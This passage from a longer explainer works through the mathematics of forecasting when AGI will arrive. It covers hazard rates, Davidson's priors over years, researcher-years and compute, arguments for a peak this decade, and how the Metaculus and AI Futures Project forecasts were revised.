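A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes later research more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. As long as φ is below 1, A ends up proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. With φ = 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in R always raises A by about 2%. Davidson adds the assumption that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He acknowledges that this assumption is not trivial, since someone could instead assign the same chance to each absolute increase in A.

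A forecast can have a heavy tail even when the forecaster is certain of the rate, if that rate applies to each percentage increase in research rather than to each year. Suppose they are certain that each doubling of total research has a 10% chance of producing AI. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals and the forecast in years is exponential. If the number stays constant, each doubling takes as long as all the work before it. The hazard after t years of work is then 0.152/t, which is 1.5% a year after ten years and 0.2% after seventy, and S(t) has a Pareto tail.

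### Three ways of counting trials

Davidson chose the researcher-year prior to match his calendar-year prior for a typical field. He took typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used about 11% a year, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.6 typical years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as about 164 failures, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 as about 41 more trials. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%, compared with 4% when the trials are calendar years.

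The probability rises by less than a factor of 2.6 because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials. At 21% a year, Davidson's forecast is 11%. If the growth rate is the same before and after 2020, past failures limit the forecast to 20%, as they do for calendar years, no matter how fast the growth. The forecast can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up or the count starts later.

His third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the compute, or number of calculations, used to train the largest AI system so far. He started with the compute one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, computing had become 10¹¹ times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent an estimated $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3. Training compute therefore grew by almost eighteen factors of ten in 64 years. For 2020 to 2036, he expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper and considered spending of either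 $100 million or $100 billion on the largest training run, which would add 3.3 or 6.3 factors of ten.

To set the chance per trial, Davidson compared compute with research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute. Total AI research had roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

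His central estimate for compute, 15%, averages these figures with three estimates based on biology. Two of the three leave out most of the past failures because they start counting only once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. They start there because developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults. He put that threshold at about 10²¹ operations, which GPT-3 had already passed by a factor of 300.

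| Type of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start in the first two rows is 2000. Starting then matters more for researcher-years than for calendar years because it removes more failures. At the central first-trial probability, it raises the researcher-year forecast only from 8% to 10%. Davidson left his central estimate at 8% because using half a virtual success would lower it by about as much as the late start would raise it.

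If a forecaster's estimate for calendar years already assumed that research and compute would grow unusually fast, switching to the other rows would count that growth twice. Davidson recommends that such a forecaster give more weight to the calendar-year row.

### An even spread over the compute range

In one of the biological estimates, Davidson put 4% on each of the twenty factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and the remaining 20% on requirements above that range. The upper limit is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. This prior gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 29% with the higher. As with the desk drawers, each failure raises the chance for the next factor of ten, whereas under Davidson's usual priors it lowers the chance.

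In a simplified version, a forecaster is sure that AI will arrive within the next twelve factors of ten of training compute and spreads that belief evenly over them. Compute grows fivefold a year at first, so the first year covers log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, factors of ten, which is 5.8% of the range. After five years, growth drops to 1.3-fold a year, or 0.11 factors of ten. Falling prices alone would provide roughly this much growth if, as Davidson assumes, computing becomes a hundred times cheaper over sixteen years.

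| Year | Chance of arrival in this year, given none before, if growth stays at 5x | The same chance if growth falls to 1.3x after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 32% | 1.5% |

The yearly chance falls from 7.6% to 1.3%, although the forecaster has learned nothing to suggest that AI is harder than they thought. Their chance for each further factor of ten has risen, from 1/12 to 1/8.5. If growth went back to fivefold a year, the yearly chance would return to about 8%. A forecaster who had lowered their estimate because they assumed a constant but unknown yearly rate would have no reason to raise it again when growth sped up.

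If the forecaster expects the slowdown from the beginning, they give AI a 29% chance of arriving in the first five years, and their median wait is 27 years. After five years without AI, the median remaining wait is 37 years. It would have been six years if growth had continued at fivefold a year.

### The case for a peak this decade

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the chance of AI per year was very elevated because the field was running through the possible inputs so quickly. He cited data from the research group Epoch showing that training compute had grown by perhaps 24 factors of ten since 1952. A little over half of those factors came before 2010 and the rest since, so on his figures compute went through each factor of ten four times as fast after 2010 as before.

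Shulman thought it unlikely that anyone could build AGI with the compute of a fruit fly living for a minute, and also unlikely that researchers would need as much compute as evolution did, since they have more efficient methods. In the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly between these limits, with some on 10²⁵ operations, some on 10³⁰ and some on 10³⁵. He would then have lowered his probability of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing at the time looked close to it. By 2023 he expected the current growth in compute to cover about half of the remaining range in ten years or so. An even spread then puts about half of the probability in those years, provided that AGI is possible at all. He thought the progress of language models supported this estimate.

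In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, describes the decline after the peak. He calls the timing of AGI "this decade or bust", by which he means only that the probability per year will be lower after this decade. Training compute for the leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and he argues that this can't continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that companies can spend on training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expects that researchers will already have made the easier discoveries.

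The yearly chance can peak this decade even if AI probably won't arrive this decade. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a human does, which puts the chance before 2030 below half. In the even-spread example, the five years with the highest growth contain only 29% of the probability.

Benjamin Todd develops the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026. He expects the main sources of progress to last until at least 2028 and to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so that either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. He treats this as a simplification, and the 2025 version, *The case for AGI by 2030*, mentions hybrid scenarios. Todd thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035.

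#### How firm the limits are

The slowdown is a forecast, but arithmetic supports it. If compute grows fourfold each year while its price falls by a factor of 1.3, spending has to triple every year. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that a $10 billion training run could be possible by around 2028. Five more years of tripling would bring the cost of one run to about $2.4 trillion.

Todd also reports that the growth of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, has already slowed somewhat. He attributes this to companies finding more effective uses for their compute, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so it can no longer grow faster than total training compute.

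Earlier limits proved too low. Davidson cautiously assumed 3.3 more factors of ten by 2036, which would take less than six years at fourfold growth a year. In a 2025 comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, 3.5 factors of ten above GPT-3. The spending figures make the current limit more convincing, but they do not establish a particular year.

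The size of the fall depends heavily on algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates that algorithmic improvements let a given amount of compute do three times as much each year. With compute itself growing fourfold a year, "effective" compute grows twelvefold. If the forecaster instead spreads belief evenly over twelve factors of ten of effective compute, the first year's chance is 9.0%. If compute growth falls to 1.3-fold after five years but algorithms keep improving threefold, the yearly chance is still 9.0%. If algorithmic growth also falls to 1.3-fold, it is 3.5%. A sharp drop therefore requires growth in both compute and algorithms to slow, as Patel expects.

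They may well slow together, since researchers use compute to test new algorithms. But Todd thinks AI systems could speed up AI research enough to fit three to five years of progress into less than one. If that happened before 2030, the growth of effective compute might not slow.

#### Slower growth and failed predictions

Abram Demski gives superintelligent AI roughly even odds of arriving by 2029, but he expects the yearly chance to plummet after 2030. He offers two reasons in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi. First, investment in computing cannot keep growing at the same rate. Second, a lack of dramatic results by then would be evidence against current methods, especially for someone who had expected success sooner.

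Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the theory that current methods will produce AI before compute grows another millionfold, with belief spread evenly over those six factors of ten. They give the other 50% to the theory that AI needs something different and has a 1% chance of arriving each year, however much compute people use. If compute grows fivefold each year, the probability of AI in the next year starts at 6.3%. Five years without AI would reduce the weight on current methods from 50% to 31%.

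| After five silent years | Next-year probability |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 5x | 9.2% |
| Growth falls to 1.3x, and the weights stay at 50% | 2.8% |
| Growth falls to 1.3x, and the weights change to reflect the failure | 2.1% |

Most of the drop here comes from slower growth. The failure alone would not have lowered the next-year probability, because the forecaster would have expected inputs to grow quickly through the remaining factors of ten.

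### Where in the range AI might be

Fast growth in inputs raises the yearly chance of AI only if the level of inputs AI requires might be in the range the field is crossing. The next table uses the same growth as before, fivefold for five years and 1.3-fold afterwards, with three different priors.

| Where the forecaster expects AI | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the next 12 factors of ten | 5.8% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
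| Evenly over the next 30 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Not in the next 4, then evenly over the following 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The first two forecasters expect a peak this decade but disagree about its height. The third expects no peak, because they think the fast growth will end before compute reaches the amounts that could produce AI. Data on compute growth can't show which of them is right. Shulman gives reasons for the ends of his range but calls the even spread between them a vague prior.

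Tsvi goes further and doubts that compute is the right input to count. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several new ideas about algorithms, of a kind most researchers never have, and sees no strong evidence that the field already has most of them. If so, an uninformed forecaster should spread the probability of AI's arrival over a long period. He doubts that working three times faster on the wrong thing would help, and gives current research programmes less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

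Demski replies that researchers can keep trying until something works, and that AI companies have already changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. His examples are training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He also says Tsvi needs a reason for treating existing AI progress as irrelevant to how hard the remaining ideas will be.

Both positions fit the equation for the yearly hazard. Demski takes x to be mostly compute, which has been growing very fast. Tsvi takes it to be the stock of deep ideas, which grows slowly and will keep growing at nearly the same rate when spending slows. A forecaster who is unsure which is right should expect some peak in the yearly hazard this decade, but a lower one than Shulman's argument implies.

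Recent results give Demski some support. 80,000 Hours reports that Todd predicted in August 2025 that, by the end of 2026, AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI systems had already exhausted the test by September 2026. This is evidence that each tenfold increase in inputs achieves more than Todd expected, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is weaker evidence about the original ideas Tsvi has in mind.

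### When AI needs several steps

If AI needs several discoveries, and each has to wait for the one before, the yearly chance starts near zero even when effort is constant. Suppose there are three steps, and each has a known hazard of 0.1 a year once researchers can begin it. AI has not arrived if they have completed none, one or two of the steps, so

S(t) = e^(−0.1t) (1 + 0.1t + (0.1t)²/2).

The three terms in the brackets correspond to zero, one and two completed steps. Only the last step can produce AI, so the hazard is 0.1 times the probability that researchers have completed exactly two steps, given that they have not completed all three.

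| Silent years | No steps complete | One step complete | Two steps complete | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 12% | 35% | 53% | 5.3% |
| 70 | 3% | 22% | 75% | 7.5% |

The yearly chance of AI keeps rising towards 10% but never reaches it. The average remaining wait shrinks from thirty years at the start to about thirteen after seventy years without AI, because the forecaster becomes more confident that researchers have reached the last step. In the long run the forecast behaves like an exponential one, with a yearly chance set by that step.

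This assumes that the forecaster knows how hard each step is. Davidson put one of his usual priors on the difficulty of each step, so long delays also suggest that the remaining steps are hard. He tried one model in which researchers must complete the steps in order and another in which they can work on them in parallel. In the parallel model, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades, and then slowly falls.

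He set the models to give the same probability of AGI within a hundred years as his single-step model, about 25% in the central case. The parallel model overtakes the single-step model after 25 to 50 years. For AGI by 2036, it gives 5.4% with two steps and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% for one. More steps raise the forecast because they shift probability from the first few decades to later ones, while the hundred-year total stays the same.

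The sequential model has the same effects, but stronger. With ten steps, it overtakes the single-step model after about fifty years. From then on, its yearly chances stay within a factor of about two of the single-step model's. This is partly because Davidson gave both models the same total chance of AGI within a hundred years, and partly because the forecaster knows only that AGI has not arrived. Davidson writes, "For all it knows, only one step remains!" Someone who thinks extra steps make AGI less likely within a hundred years has to lower that total separately.

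Knowing how many steps remain can change a forecast much more. In the three-step example, a forecaster who knows only that AI has not arrived after seventy years gives it a 54% chance of arriving in the next ten. That chance rises to 63% if they learn that one step remains and falls to 26% if they learn that two remain.

Steps can also depend on compute. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu count a few major abilities that AI gained over about ten years, such as playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about code and mathematics. They suggest that one appeared for roughly every thousandfold increase in compute. If AI needs one more such ability, fivefold yearly growth would provide the compute in just over four years. If yearly growth falls to 1.3-fold after five years, two more abilities would take 27 years and three would take 53. The count is uncertain because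 people chose the past steps after seeing them, and nobody has a reliable list of the steps that remain.

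## How published AI forecasts have moved as time passed

Most published AI forecasts give a median arrival date and one or two other points on the probability distribution. From these, a reader can work out the chance of arrival in each year and how the forecast should change if a year passes without AI arriving. When the forecasters publish again a year later, the reader can compare the actual change with the expected one.

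### The yearly chances behind a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work. He gave it a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

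The current term ends in January 2029, about 2.85 years after the essay. By then, the probability of no arrival falls from 100% to 72%. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant over that period, it is 1 − 0.72^(1/2.85), or 11%. Over the next four-year term, the probability of no arrival falls from 72% to 37%, so the yearly chance rises to 1 − (0.37/0.72)^(1/4), or 15%.

| Period | Probability in March 2026 | Yearly chance, given no arrival before | Probability if the current term passes silently |
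|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 11% | 0% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 15% | 49% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | about 6% or less until 2050 | 33% |

The last yearly chance comes from Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which ends after 2050. So he gave at least a 10% chance of no arrival by 2050.

Kokotajlo's median was 2030, about four years away. If the current term passes without AI, his median remaining time will again be about four years, much as it would under an exponential prior. If the next term also passes without AI, that median will rise to about eight years, because the yearly chances are lower after 2033.

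The yearly chance can vary within a term, which an average doesn't show. For the median to fall in mid-2030, the yearly chance must be about 22% from January 2029 until then and 11% for the rest of the term. The single most likely year was 2028, although Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The hazard peaks later than the most likely year because it is the probability of arrival divided by the probability that AI has not yet arrived, which shrinks over time.

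Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years. These figures imply a yearly chance of 3.5% for the first three years, 5.7% for the next two and 6.5% from then until 2038, falling to an average of 1.8% after that.

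A quick test for a long tail is the ratio of the 90th-percentile wait to the median wait. The ratio is 3.3 for any exponential prior, about 8 for Ord's forecast and more than 6 for Kokotajlo's, so both forecasts allow for much longer delays than an exponential with the same median. The test cannot show that a tail is heavy in the strict sense, because that depends on probabilities beyond the last dates Ord and Kokotajlo gave.

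In February 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast with a much thinner tail. He expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. If that meant 50% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030, the yearly chance of arrival from 2028 to 2030, assuming it had not already happened, would average 54%. If such AI has not come by 2029, a forecaster with those numbers should be very confident that it is about to arrive, and should drop the theory behind the forecast if 2030 also passes without it.

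Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord with his own rough forecast for the full automation of AI research and development, giving it a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. That works out to a yearly chance of 11% in the first half of the five years and 15% in the second, almost the same as Kokotajlo's. But the two forecasts are for different events, because full automation of AI research is a narrower threshold than AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Greenblatt agreed with Ord that forecasts should be wide but disagreed about what to do, because he thinks work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives early has more influence on the outcome.

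### What Metaculus forecasters did

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them into a community prediction. Ord reproduces a graph from 80,000 Hours in which the average wait until AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. AGI's absence alone can never move a median date earlier, so five years without AGI can shorten a 50-year wait only to 45. The other 40 years of the fall must come from new evidence, changes of mind or changes in who was forecasting.

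Recent changes have been less regular. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and another, with a harder threshold, about the first "general AI system". The median forecast wait for the weaker system was 21 months in July 2025, 24 months in June 2026 and 10 months in late October 2026. For the harder threshold, it was 83 months in August 2025, 91 in October 2025, 75 in July 2026 and 48 in late October 2026. Forecasters with an exponential prior and no evidence beyond the system's absence so far would have kept each wait constant.

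The quartiles, the dates by which a forecast gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival, allow a better comparison. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had quartiles of December 2025, May 2027 and May 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between quartiles, about 34% of it lay before 20 June 2026. If the system has not arrived by that date, 66% remains, and the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 67% (34% plus half of 66%), around May 2029. The same method works for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which had quartiles of November 2027, July 2032 and December 2041 in August 2025.

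| Threshold and original median | Date of later forecast | Median if the wait had stayed constant | Median from silence alone | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, May 2027 | June 2026 | April 2028 | May 2029 | June 2028 |
| Weakly general AI, May 2027 | October 2026 | August 2028 | October 2029 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system, July 2032 | September 2026 | August 2033 | September 2034 | February 2033 |
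| First general AI system, July 2032 | October 2026 | October 2033 | January 2035 | November 2030 |

The fourth column is approximate. Forecasts usually give less probability to later dates, and a curve that allowed for this would put the medians some months earlier. The September figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

In June 2026, Metaculus had a median of June 2028 for weakly general AI, only two months later than if the median wait had stayed constant. An exponential prior would keep the wait constant, but the quartiles from the year before don't fit one. That earlier forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival within five months and a median of less than two years, with a long tail after that. The absence of weakly general AI should by itself have moved the median about two years later, but it moved only about thirteen months. Other evidence, or other changes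 in the community, offset the rest.

By late October 2026, the median forecast for the harder threshold had moved 27 months earlier in under two months. Both medians were then well before the dates that a forecast based only on AI's absence so far would give.

Metaculus's October median for weakly general AI, September 2027, may be too early because some forecasts were out of date. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast date, so at least a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a system had already met the criteria and was awaiting confirmation, but others may not have updated old forecasts. If all the probability on past dates was out of date, removing it would move the median to about November 2028. The harder question does not have this problem, since its lower quartile was March 2028.

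### Why progress can outweigh silence

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast theory, with a 20% yearly chance of AI arriving, and a slow theory, with a 2% yearly chance. A year without AI multiplies the odds of the fast theory by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Any other evidence from that year multiplies the odds again by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given the fast theory and no arrival, divided by its probability given the slow theory and no arrival.

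| Other evidence during the silent year | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the fast theory afterwards | Next-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely under the fast theory | 0.5 | 29% | 7.2% |
| None | 1 | 45% | 10.1% |
| Twice as likely under the fast theory | 2 | 62% | 13.2% |
| Five times as likely | 5 | 80% | 16.5% |

At the start, the probability that AI would arrive within the next year was 11%. To offset the evidence from a year without AI arriving, the progress seen only has to be 1.23 times as likely under the fast theory as under the alternative. After five such years, it would have to be 2.8 times as likely.

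Real disagreements between forecasters can be just as hard to settle by waiting. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 72% chance of no arrival by January 2029, and Ord's implied about a 90% chance of no arrival by a few weeks later. If both used the same threshold for arrival, almost three years without it would multiply the odds in Kokotajlo's favour by 0.8. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally would still assign a 44% probability to Kokotajlo's.

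A drawback of evidence of progress is that people have to judge its likelihood ratio. Two careful people may disagree about whether a new coding system favours the fast theory by a factor of 1.2 or 5, whereas they can easily establish that AI has not arrived if they define it clearly.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published their revisions in enough detail to separate some of the causes. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. They said this was mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before full automation. The shift therefore came from a change in the model, since a few more months without full automation could not have justified such a large revision.

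FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community also moved their forecasts later between 2025 and 2026. In its comparison, Benjamin Todd was the only person whose forecast moved earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the comparison who updated their forecast moved it earlier.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasting model relied on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which measure how long a coding task AI can complete. In April, the forecasters assumed that this length was doubling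 every four to four and a half months.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison lets them learn from 2025 even though the forecast event was never likely to happen that year.

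#### Learning from intermediate steps

The AI Futures Project's update of August 2026 includes a simple model that shows how this works. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1. If the present uplift is u, the doubling time is d, and the automated coder requires an uplift of 20, the remaining wait is

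d × log₂(19/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The remaining wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift. With that uplift and a five-month doubling time, the date would be around the end of April 2030.

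The median estimates put an automated coder more than twelve months away, so a year without one is almost no evidence about whether the model is right. The uplift measured at the end of that year is much stronger evidence. If it has reached 6.3, the trend has held and nine months remain. If it has reached only 3, the doubling time has been twelve months, and at that pace 39 months remain, two and a half years more than if the trend had held.

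The August update also used two other methods, one based on METR's task lengths and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than it would be if separate teams had produced the estimates, because the same forecasters chose the inputs to all three. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

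Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors it left out. His figures imply a yearly chance of 24% until 2030 and 13% over the next five years. They also imply a median wait of about two and a half years from August 2026, which will rise to five years if January 2030 comes without an automated coder.

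A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make such forecasts more certain. The reply was that it should on average, but that uncertainty might grow if the event seemed further away, because the probability would then spread over more years in the tail. Growth in computing power and the number of researchers is also slower in those later years, which spreads the dates out further.

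#### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its forecasters had not settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing development, and some had explicitly assumed that nobody would. The difference between the April and August dates may therefore reflect both a change in beliefs and a change in the question.

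The condition also affects how to interpret a year in which AI does not arrive. If companies stop training new systems for six months, the lack of an arrival in those months is little evidence of how difficult the remaining work is. A forecaster should count mainly the time when development was continuing. A forecast of the actual arrival date must add back the possibility of a slowdown.

People can also change a forecast after rethinking the same evidence. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this after looking more closely at their own numbers, and added that their views weren't very stable on reflection. Small changes between two published medians may reflect only this kind of rethinking.

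#### The jump in November 2026

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

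In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz also reports that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

Surprises of this kind make forecasts move unevenly. Suppose a piece of news has a 4% chance of appearing and would raise the probability of arrival before 2029 from 50% to 80%. If the news does not appear, the probability should fall by 30 × 0.04/0.96, or 1.25 percentage points, by conservation of expected evidence. A consistent forecaster would therefore make many small downward revisions and an occasional large upward one.

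Mowshowitz thinks much of this jump corrected earlier mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a rapid internal pace, and he argues that forecasters should have taken this into account months earlier. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

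Some evidence supports the charge that forecasters reacted too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Most forecasts, including his own, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, made some of the slowest forecasts, while leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. But these forecasts all covered the same eighteen months, so one unexpectedly fast period could have caused most of them to be too slow. They are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of errors on unrelated questions would be.

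Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too heavily on tests with tidy, automatically checkable tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's results implied. If practical work is holding back AI's arrival, this evidence favours a later date, and forecasters should give METR's estimate less weight. METR's estimate also has a wide range. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

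Saying beforehand which evidence would matter makes it harder to choose a likelihood ratio to fit a preferred conclusion. In the title of a post cited by 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt says that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive. A forecaster who makes such a commitment should also move their forecast slightly later if the evidence does not appear.

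### Curves fitted to survey answers

Surveys reach many more people but collect only a few numbers from each. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that the expected wait became about 30% shorter between the two surveys, while the combined 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries. Another year without such machines can't explain a shift to earlier dates, though differences in who responded could explain part of it.

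AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points, such as the dates by which they think arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's points, then averages the fitted curves. The gamma distribution here describes the wait itself, whereas in the derivation of the Lomax distribution it described the unknown rate. Its tail eventually falls exponentially, so no respondent's fitted curve has a heavy tail. The tail of the average can still fall slowly for centuries, because at late dates it depends mostly on the respondents who expect the longest waits.

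Ord's forecast shows how much the choice of curve can matter. If he had given only two points, 10% by year 3 and 50% by year 12, Weibull, gamma and lognormal curves could all fit them exactly. All three would also give 19% to 21% by year 5, which agrees with his 1 in 5. The last row of the table uses a power law to connect his median with his actual 90% point.

| Curve | Wait until arrival is 90% likely | Median remaining time after 12 silent years |
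|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 29 years | 8 years |
| Gamma | 32 years | 9 years |
| Lognormal | 48 years | 13 years |
| Power law through Ord's own 90% point | 100 years | 18 years |

An analyst who fitted a gamma curve to the first two points would conclude that Ord was 90% confident of arrival within 32 years, when he had a century in mind. After twelve years without arrival, the same analyst would estimate a remaining wait half as long as the power law gives. A third point at a late date removes most of this error. If all three points are early, the analyst's choice of curve determines the tail.

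#### Medians that assume arrival

A forecaster or survey can also report a median that assumes AI arrives by a certain date. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at 80%, and give 2050 as the median year if it does.

The forecaster's probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%. Their unconditional median is the year by which the probability of AGI reaches 50%, which is when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the remaining 40 percentage points are spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, that year is about 2062. It is somewhat earlier if more of the probability falls soon after 2050. The calculation is only approximate for a survey panel, because the respondent with the median date may not be the one with the median probability.

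A median conditional on arrival before 2100 also does not show the full effect of AGI's absence so far. Suppose 2050 comes without AGI. The forecaster then has 40 of the original 100 percentage points left on the years before 2100 and 20 on later dates or never, so the chance of arrival before 2100 has fallen from 80% to 67%. Under the even spread, the new conditional median would be about 2075, which does not reflect that fall, while the unconditional median would be about 2087.

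## Choosing a prior for AI arrival: a worked forecast

A forecaster who would rather build a forecast than adopt a published one can choose a prior in five steps:

1. Define arrival, and fix the date from which the forecast runs.
2. Ask whether anyone knows the yearly chance, or whether it is itself uncertain.
3. Ask whether that chance will change as the growth of research and computing power changes.
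4. Choose a probability that AI never arrives.
5. Calculate the forecast after one, five and ten silent years, and adjust the prior if those figures look unreasonable.

Before adopting the prior, the forecaster should take the last step and decide how to update if AI has not arrived after five years, in 2031. Someone who waits until then to decide can easily pick the update that best supports their original view. Davidson worked in a similar way when he chose his inputs. He sometimes began with a judgement about what the final probabilities should be, then changed the inputs until they matched it.

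### Choosing a definition

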